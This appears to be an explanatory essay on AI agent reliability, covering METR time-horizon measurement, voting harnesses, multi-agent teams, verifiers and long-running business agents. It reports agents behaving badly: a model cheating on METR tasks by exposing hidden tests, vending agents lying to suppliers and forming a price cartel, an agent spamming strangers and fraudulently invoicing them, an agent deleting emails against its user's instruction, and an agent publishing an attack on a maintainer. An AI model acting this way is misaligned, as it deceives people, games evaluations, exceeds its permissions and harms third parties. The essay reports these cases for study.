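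Measuring 99% reliability directly would take far more tasks, which METR estimates at about 300 highly varied ones in each range of lengths. Almost none could have scoring errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Hamilton thinks researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the two curves apart where one predicts a failure rate of 0.01%.

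The choice of curve can even make the 50% horizon fall when an agent's results improve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, the agent's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallow. A shallow curve predicts more success on long tasks, where there are few results to constrain it. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

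The choice of curve matters little for some purposes. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming problems, exponential and logistic curves ranked the AI models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar size. The study describes the logistic curve as a convenient form that does not explain how a model's reasoning breaks down. The choice matters more for forecasting. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four models of progress that fit the past equally well but disagree strongly about the future.

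### How far to trust the human times

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November set are also estimates. The top of the trend therefore depends heavily on estimates of how long tasks would take people.

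Such guesses are often far off. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of three. The longest estimates are also likely to be too high, which makes the best agents look better than they are. One correction for this lowered the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of 60% or none at all.

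Leaving out failed human attempts, by contrast, makes agents' horizons look shorter. METR ignored these attempts when it calculated task lengths, although someone who gives up after five hours would have needed longer than that to finish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included them, and the agents' horizons rose by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

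The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. This is to be expected, because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every agent's horizon changes by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest experts, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and true progress would be faster than the trend shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

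The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these adjustments. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over 7. A handful of AI research tasks caused nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the model is simply good at that kind of work. So the doubling time is much better established than any one model's horizon.

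### Whether an extra hour always adds the same difficulty

METR fits its curve by assuming that every doubling in the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Their method predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's on all twelve measures they used.

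Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time humans needed, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction mainly affects older models, whose horizons lay in that flat range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty may level off or rise steeply again on tasks longer than those METR has tested.

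Simple compounding does not easily explain the flat region. If the hazard rate were constant, an agent that succeeds on 90% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on about 21% (0.9¹⁵) of 30-minute tasks. But METR's agents did nearly as well on the longer tasks as on the shorter ones. Over that range, a task's difficulty for them depended little on how much work it contained.

### Clean tasks and cheating

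METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored. A 2-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer with no knowledge of the project could do in 2 hours. Someone who knew the code well might need far less time, so an agent with an 8-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace a day of that person's work. Developers also train models on this kind of automatically scored task (see the section on training). METR writes in its note on limits that this makes it hard to build a test that doesn't overestimate performance in practice.

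Horizons also vary greatly between fields. METR applied the method to other fields and found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. In some kinds of work, how long a task takes a human may not predict whether a model succeeds. OpenAI found no relationship between a model's success at freelance programming jobs and their price, which presumably rises with the time they take. METR has no explanation for this.

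Even a clear specification doesn't guarantee a clear score. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

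| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting these attempts as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can exploit the test. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from the model's other scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors.

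## Whether extra components make unreliable agents reliable

An agent that is highly reliable only on very short tasks could complete long tasks reliably if a developer split the work into short pieces and caught the mistakes in each. In the repair formula, the extra components would raise *r*, the share of errors repaired, without changing the model. Researchers have tried this with voting, teams of agents and automatic tests.

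### Voting on a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system called MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a resting place and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models working alone failed beyond five or six disks, or about 60 moves.

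MAKER makes a separate series of calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, for every move. Each call receives the rules, a procedure to follow, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. No call includes a long history of the model's own mistakes, so the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found cannot build up.

The harness repeats each call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. To see how much this helps, suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case because scattered wrong votes are easier to beat.

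Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it contains *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*^(*w* + *k*)(1 − *p*)^*w*. Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins this sequence, which has probability *p*^*w*(1 − *p*)^(*w* + *k*). The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second, whatever *w* is. The same ratio therefore holds between all the right outcomes and all the wrong ones. One answer must eventually win, so the right answer wins with probability

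*p*^*k*/(*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

The chance of completing *s* steps without error is this expression raised to the power *s*. The table shows the results when *p* is 0.99.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong step | Average votes per step | Success over a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 2.0 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 3.1 | 36% |
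| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes instead of three takes a third more votes and raises the chance of success from 36% to 99%. Each vote added to the required lead multiplies the number of steps the system can handle by 99, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. The chance of success still declines exponentially with length for any fixed lead, but a developer can offset the decline by increasing the lead slightly.

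GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error in 1,000 steps. At that rate, a lead of two would give about a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and a lead of three about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues chose three. They also had the harness discard any response that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because about 10% of very long responses were wrong. MAKER then completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

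This is strong evidence for composition. Without voting, a model with this error rate would have had no practical chance of finishing. Adding a vote counter and a filter for suspicious responses enabled it to finish.

### What the voting depends on

MAKER needed a person to divide the task in advance. Every prompt contained the procedure, which alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model only had to apply this procedure. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could do the same, and that they tested execution rather than "insight", their term for coming up with plans and strategies.

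They began to address the harder problem with a version in which agents also propose ways of dividing a task and vote on them. It multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and got 95% of six-digit products right, well above the same model working alone. But multiplication divides neatly into smaller multiplications, and it is unclear how many valuable tasks can be divided as neatly.

The harness also needs steps that can be solved separately and answers that can be compared. In the puzzle, the position of the disks contains all the information needed for the next move, and the harness can test whether two answers match exactly. But two correct fixes for a software bug may have almost no lines in common, and whether either one works can depend on code in another file. Larger steps don't solve this, because errors accumulate within each step. If each vote covered a block of 1,000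 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one attempt in 23,000 would have no errors, so the harness would need tens of thousands of attempts before a correct block collected a few votes.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes a similar voting system, justifies it on the grounds that each call uses a different random seed. But different seeds do not help if the model misreads a question the same way almost every time. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls the result "confabulation consensus", where many agents agree on a wrong answer for similar reasons.

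Suppose that at one of the million steps, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the right answer wins that step with probability 0.4³/(0.4³ + 0.6³), or 23%, so the whole run has at most a 23% chance of success. Requiring a four-vote lead lowers this to 16%, because a larger required lead favours the more frequent answer.

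MAKER came fairly close to this problem. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times, so errors did not repeat often. But in the full run, step 10,241 needed 18 votes. Both wrong candidates came from misreading the bottom disk of a stack as the top one, and both proposed putting disk 13 on top of disk 2. The harness counted them as different answers only because their resulting positions were written differently. If they had matched, the wrong move would have had more votes. The rules forbid that move, so a few lines of code checking legality would have rejected it immediately.

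### Components that get in each other's way

Most developers add different kinds of components rather than more votes. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested whether planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection work together. Liu added each component as a block of instructions in the prompt and ran all 32 on/off combinations on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with smaller selections on Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

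The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HotpotQA scores, which here range from 0 to 100, measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

| Model and test | Tools alone | Best combination tested | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, HotpotQA (average of 10 runs) | 23.3 | 23.3 (tools alone) | 17.7 |
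| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 22% | 43% (tools, reasoning, reflection) | 24% |
| Llama 70B, HotpotQA | 36.9 | 44.1 (tools, reflection) | 37.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 39.6 | 39.8 (all five) | 39.8 |

Removing planning and memory from the full set of components raised the small model's mathematics score from 24% to 43%. On HotpotQA, adding structured reasoning to tools lowered the score from 23.3 to 21.5, and adding reflection instead lowered it to 19.3. If the two losses added up, using both would give 17.5. The actual score was 22.0, so predicting the combined effect from separate tests would have overstated the loss.

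Liu ranked the components by Shapley value, which is the average change in score from adding a component, taken over every possible order of adding all five. On HotpotQA with the small model, tools raised the score by an average of 17.7 points, structured reasoning by 2.8 and reflection by 0.4, while memory lowered it by 1.6 and planning by 2.9. The value for tools is somewhat inflated because the tool instructions also contained the command for submitting an answer.

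Interference is clearly possible, but how often it occurs in working agents is uncertain. Each run allowed only four steps, so a plan or a memory had little chance to help. The components were also only instructions, unlike Voyager's skill library, which clearly helped. Only the HotpotQA result for the small model comes from repeated runs. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the advantage of the best combination could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13), and for Claude Haiku the choice of combination made no detectable difference. Stronger models seem better at ignoring instructions they don't need. If so, extra components would do them less harm but might also add nothing.

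### Teams of agents on a fixed budget

Another common addition is more agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another's answers. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and checks the results. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and lets the other agents message one another.

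The researchers gave every arrangement the same tools and the same total number of tokens. The table shows average success rates across the models.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
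| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Teams were far better at financial analysis, where one agent could study company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations. The orchestrator combined their findings. Debate produced small gains in web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). The differences on bugs and command-line tasks are less certain because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks.

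Every kind of team had a crafting success rate 39% to 70% below the single agent's. Crafting is sequential. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in the grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although the first two jobs needed hardly any work. Because the token budget was fixed, every message between agents left fewer tokens for the task.

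These teams divided a fixed amount of computation, which isolates the effect of organisation, while MAKER used at least three times as much computation as a single pass. The results therefore show that splitting up sequential work is a bad use of a fixed amount of computation, but they don't show that adding computation for checking would fail.

Coordination takes more computation as teams grow. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns rises with the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a large team roughly triples the turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, and used more in larger teams. The best team size therefore depends on the work and the budget.

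Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible, since there are fewer failures left to prevent, but the evidence is too weak to support such a precise threshold. The debating team improved on a single agent that already completed 63% of the office tasks. The interaction behind the threshold is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for similarities between results from the same benchmark.

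### How errors spread through a team

The most quoted figures from the experiment are for "error amplification", which estimates the extra work caused by failures of coordination, based on the tokens in the records of each run. Kim and colleagues put it at 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones, compared with 1 for a single agent. The first figure does not mean that independent teams make 17 times as many errors.

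The effect on results was much smaller. On average across the benchmarks, independent teams failed 63% of their tasks, single agents 53%, and the other three kinds of team between 52% and 55%. Error amplification had no significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other differences, such as efficiency.

The types of error do support the idea that checking helps. Agents in independent teams left out necessary information in 24.1% of cases, which is within the range for single agents. With an orchestrator to check the work, this fell to 8.3%. But 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams involved misunderstandings or conflicts between agents, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

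MAKER's agents worked alone, like those in Kim and colleagues' independent teams, but its harness compared their answers at every step before continuing. The independent teams had no such comparison, so any agent's mistake could go straight into the final output. Adding agents improves reliability only if the system uses their disagreements to stop errors.

Even then, the system has to act on what it finds. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) read the complete records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, or about three fifths of all the failures, no agent acted on the evidence.

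### The same checks around a strong model and a weak one

In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (October 2026), the software developer Naresh Jain measured what automatic tests add to a coding agent by having agents build the same web service ten times with the tests and ten times without. The service had to search for products, pass orders to another system and respond correctly when that system failed. Jain calls the tests a "behavioral harness", but they were added to an ordinary harness, OpenAI's Codex, which ran the agents in both conditions.

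All the agents received a detailed description of the service. Those with the checks also received machine-readable specifications, examples, and tools for testing their code against these specifications and examples as they worked. Afterwards, a separate program ran 178 acceptance tests that no agent had seen. A run counted as a success only if the service passed all of them.

| Model | Extra checks | Successful runs | Average tokens | Average cost |
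|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | No | 10 of 10 | 1.1 million | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | 10 of 10 | 11.3 million | $2.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 3 of 10 | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 10 of 10 | Not given | $0.27 |

The checks did not change the result for Sol, the stronger model, but they increased its token use more than tenfold and nearly tripled the time it took. Luna, a cheaper model, usually failed without the checks and always succeeded with them. Luna with the checks also cost a third less than Sol without them.

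The services Luna wrote that were rejected still passed 94.8% of the functional tests, according to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a summary of Jain's article by an AI agent called Foma. Typical mistakes were returning the wrong status code after a timeout and reading a setting under a slightly wrong name. The model could write the service, but it needed a precise way to find where its version differed from the specification.

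An improvement from 3 to 10 successes is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.003 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples). But an agent with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten runs about one time in twenty, so the result does not establish near-perfect reliability. The experiment also covered only one service, which had an unusually detailed description, and the models were set to low reasoning effort. The checks were added together with the specifications and examples, so the results cannot be used to tell how much each contributed.

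### What makes a verifier worth adding

A verifier can succeed where voting fails because it needs only one right answer among the attempts. Luna, for example, was right 30% of the time without help. If its wrong answers all agreed, voting until one answer led by three votes would select the right one only 7% of the time.

Suppose an agent is right with probability *p*, and a verifier accepts right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. The harness asks for fresh answers until the verifier accepts one. A right answer is accepted on any given attempt with probability *pa* and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*b*, so the odds that the final answer is right are

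*pa*/((1 − *p*)*b*).

The odds that an accepted answer is right are the agent's own odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by *a*/*b*, where *a* and *b* are the verifier's chances of accepting a right answer and a wrong one. With *p* = 0.3, a test suite that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 100. The final answer is then right 98% of the time, after 3.3 attempts on average. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by only 1.125, which raises the success rate from 30% to 33%.

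A second call to the same model is often a poor verifier in this sense. If the model misread the specification when writing the code, it may misread it again when checking the code, so *b* is highest for the errors the check should catch. Model verifiers also get worse on long tasks, where they are most needed. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models find the first wrong step in an agent's run, and their accuracy was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of runs.

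*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its mathematical theory of agent networks. The theory covers checks that are sound when they give a verdict, and the paper describes a structural resemblance to MAKER's division into steps with cross-checking. The theory does not cover debate in general, because a debating agent can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

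A verifier must be more accurate when its judgement replaces the agent's than when it only prompts a fresh attempt. If a question has two possible answers and the verifier always makes the final choice, the final accuracy is the verifier's. A verifier that is right 95% of the time would then lower a 99% reliable agent's accuracy to 95%. Kambhampati and colleagues saw this kind of loss when GPT-4 criticised its own graph colourings.

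Extra checks are therefore most useful when the verifier is more accurate than the agent, particularly on the agent's typical mistakes, and when the failures it prevents are serious enough to justify the resources it uses. Checking that a move is legal, running a unit test and validating a formal plan all meet both conditions. Jain's continuous checks met them for Luna but not for Sol, which had no failures to prevent in ten runs. For a model like Sol, Jain recommends running the acceptance tests once at the end, although he has not yet measured how well that works. A final test uses few resources and can still block a faulty result, provided the harness does not let the agent finish until the test passes.

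## What agents did when left running

A final acceptance test suits a web service, which is eventually finished, but not ongoing work such as running a shop or managing an inbox, where a bad decision on one day can affect all the days after it. Several groups have left agents running on this kind of work for days, weeks or a simulated year. Their records contain little information about success rates, but a lot of detail about what started an agent's actions, what people still had to do and how the runs went wrong.

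### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses. They designed *Vending-Bench* (2025) around a job whose steps are all easy, so that the only difficulty is keeping it up over time. In the simulation, an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the site of a vending machine. It has to find suppliers on the web, order by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies using real information about them, and an economic model calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer.

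The harness is a simple loop that gives the model the last 30,000 tokens of history, three kinds of storage for notes, and a sub-agent that does the physical work. Most tool calls advance the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and one skips to the next morning, when a message lists the sales and any new email. If the model responds without calling a tool, the harness sends the line "Continue on your mission by using your tools" and the run continues. No person takes part once the run has started. The run ends after 2,000 messages, which takes five to ten hours of real time, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee ten days in a row.

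Each model had five runs, and the results varied enormously. Net worth here includes unsold stock.

| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| A person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |

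Sonnet's average was more than twice the person's result, but two of its five runs made no gain and one sold nothing. The comparison with people is weak because it includes only one person, who played for five hours.

Most breakdowns began when the agent told the sub-agent to restock on the morning of a supplier's expected delivery date, although the goods would not arrive until later that day. The sub-agent reported an error, which the agent could have resolved by waiting a few hours. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business had closed and, when the $2 fee continued, emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. It then answered the harness's reminders with refusals for hundreds of messages until the run ended. In one o3-mini run, the agent spent about 1,300 messages describing the tool it was going to use without ever calling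 it. Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action over goods that had already arrived, shortening its deadlines from thirty days to one second.

Recoveries were rare and slow. In a Gemini 2.0 Flash run, the model wrote at message 245 that the business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it found that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It then stocked the machine and made some sales.

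Backlund and Petersson checked whether the breakdowns came when the agent's memory filled up. The harness limited this memory to 30,000 tokens, although the models could take at least 100,000. For each of nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the memory filled up. The correlation was only 0.167, and they concluded that a growing input could not fully explain the breakdowns.

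That correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and did not fill its memory until day 111. Among the other eight models the correlation is 0.81. Even so, a high correlation wouldn't show that full memory causes breakdowns, because an agent that does little each simulated day will tend to fill its memory later and stop selling later. The timing is better evidence for Vending-Bench's conclusion that full memory is not the cause. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory was full. Giving GPT-4o mini a longer history also made its results worse. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found may be a likelier cause. Once the last 30,000 tokens consist mostly of refusals, another refusal is the natural continuation, though Vending-Bench did not test this.

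### The 2026 scores

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515 (± $1,074), while Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 (± $2,094). The best models used their tools at a steady rate all year with no sign of decline, so the collapses of 2025 are no longer typical of them. But according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's result.

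Because of the new tools, the models can't be credited with all the progress since the first version. Within the second version, successive models take the same test, and their results differ widely. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Grok 4.3 averaged $35 and Grok 4.7 $10,537. Some newer models did worse than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5, and Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk that shares its short title with the paper, Petersson (2026) attributes the Opus 4.8 result to Anthropic's removal of some training meant to teach business skills. He has not tested this explanation, but if he is right, it supports the second view, because an ability disappeared with the training that had produced it.

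The agents made some of the money by lying. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model to lie in these tests. When several agents ran machines at the same location, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. The agents were prompted to make a profit, with no mention of any of these methods.

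It is uncertain how far such behaviour would carry over to real trade. Petersson describes a run in which Claude Fable considered withholding a refund, reasoning that the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. A final balance also does not show how an agent earned its money. *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending benchmark, therefore tracks the agent's work at individual sites and how its performance changes over time.

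### Claude runs a real shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and named the agent Claudius. They told the model, in a prompt Willison quotes, that it owned a vending machine and should make a profit. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack. A message from an employee was enough to start it working. People did the physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven such machines in different offices, describes the same division of work. The agents made every business decision, and Andon's staff helped with orders and restocking on request, for a fee.

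In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a shop. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but the shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". For a while, Claudius claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. It went back to normal after falsely explaining the episode as an April Fool's joke.

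The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, changed both the model and the harness. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. Anthropic added a customer database, better information about stock, a second agent called Clothius to make merchandise, and a third, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. The business also expanded to New York and London, and its loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

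Some additions helped more than others. Anthropic thought one of the most useful was a procedure requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Clothius's merchandise sold at a profit. Seymour Cash was supposed to impose discipline, but it approved most of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers, and the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". One would expect this from a verifier built on the same kind of model as the agent it supervises. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that people could still manipulate the shop and that it ran into legal trouble.

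These judgements are Anthropic's impressions. Anthropic acknowledges that the phases were not clearly separated, because the team kept revising the harness throughout. Newer models also arrived in the same months, so the profit figures can't show whether the models or the procedures rescued the business. Friendly customers in an AI company's office may also have helped. Wall Street Journal reporters talked a similar machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

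### Cafés, shops and start-ups

Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses in 2026, including a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and radio stations. The agents running the shop and the café advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired people. People still did work there, but an agent directed them.

The café shows how misleading a short record can be. Two weeks after it opened, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Over the next few months the café lost 6,000 (Petersson does not name the currency), and at one point the agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed to a 99% discount. Andon Labs switched the agent to GPT-5.5, which seemed to do better and was harder to manipulate. But Gemini had managed the café during the unusual demand that followed the newspaper coverage, and GPT-5.5 took over in calmer conditions.

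GPT-5.5 made a subtler mistake when asked to justify the café's opening hours. It examined past sales, found none outside those hours and concluded that the hours were the best possible, even though the café had never been open at any other time. This kind of mistake wouldn't produce an error message or fail a test, so an agent could repeat it for years.

Two experiments with new businesses removed nearly all human help. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five businesses that they devised themselves. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, web hosting and access to advertising, but could not send unsolicited messages to strangers. After 77 hours, all fifteen had lost money.

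| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra, the least active agent, ranked first on profit because it spent the least while the others lost money. The losses are weaker evidence about the agents than the headline suggests, because three days is very little time for a new business to become profitable and there were no human founders for comparison.

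The other experiment suggests that the ban on unsolicited messages mattered. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. After email providers blocked the agent running on Qwen 3.8, it used the payment company Stripe to invoice strangers a total of $12,431 for work it had not done. The researchers voided all the invoices. Auto-GPT's users had worried about agents that would not stop, but almost every agent in this experiment chose to use its pausing tool to sleep for most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours without a break.

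### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home. The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks when she connected it to her main email account in February 2026. TechBriefly (2026) quotes her instruction: "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." The agent then deleted more than 200 emails.

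Yue posted screenshots of the conversation. According to Willison, they show the agent running commands to search and delete email in bulk, including one with the comment "Nuclear option", while Yue asked what was going on. Her messages from her phone did not stop it, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

Dataconomy reports that the likely cause was the size of the main inbox, which triggered compaction and left the instruction to wait out of the shortened history. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from Yue, and nobody has published the full log or repeated the run with the instruction kept in place. Coverage by outlets such as Fortune (2026) and an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), add no independent evidence because both are based on her posts.

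The agent's apology does not help explain why it deleted the emails. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, it wrote, "I violated it. You're right to be upset", and promised not to do it again. But Yue had just told it that it had deleted emails without her approval, so it could have written this whether or not the original instruction was still in its context. The promise could affect later sessions only if the agent saved the rule to a file that the harness loads.

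Yue's rule was a sentence in the context, so the harness could drop it and the model could ignore it. A simple precaution would have prevented both: having the harness itself block any delete command she had not approved.

### The attack on a maintainer

In the same month, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a request to add a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because, according to Actuarial Review, the project's policy required a human contributor. The account, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. 404 Media quotes the post, which accused him of "gatekeeping" and of closing the request because he did not want contributions from AI agents.

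The code request, the refusal and the blog post are all public. Willison (2026) judged that the account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent later published an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

The operator's role is less certain. Shambaugh later reported that the operator had come forward anonymously and shared the agent's personality file, which included instructions to have strong opinions and the line "Don't stand down." The operator denied having asked for the post or read it in advance. If this is true, a person supplied the combative character and the permission to publish, and the model worked out whom to attack and how. Outsiders can't check the denial, because the operator could have requested the post without leaving a public trace. 404 Media therefore calls the author an "alleged AI agent".

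The news site Ars Technica reported on the case using quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. Shambaugh guessed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that a chatbot had invented them after failing to open his blog. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated them.

### Moltbook

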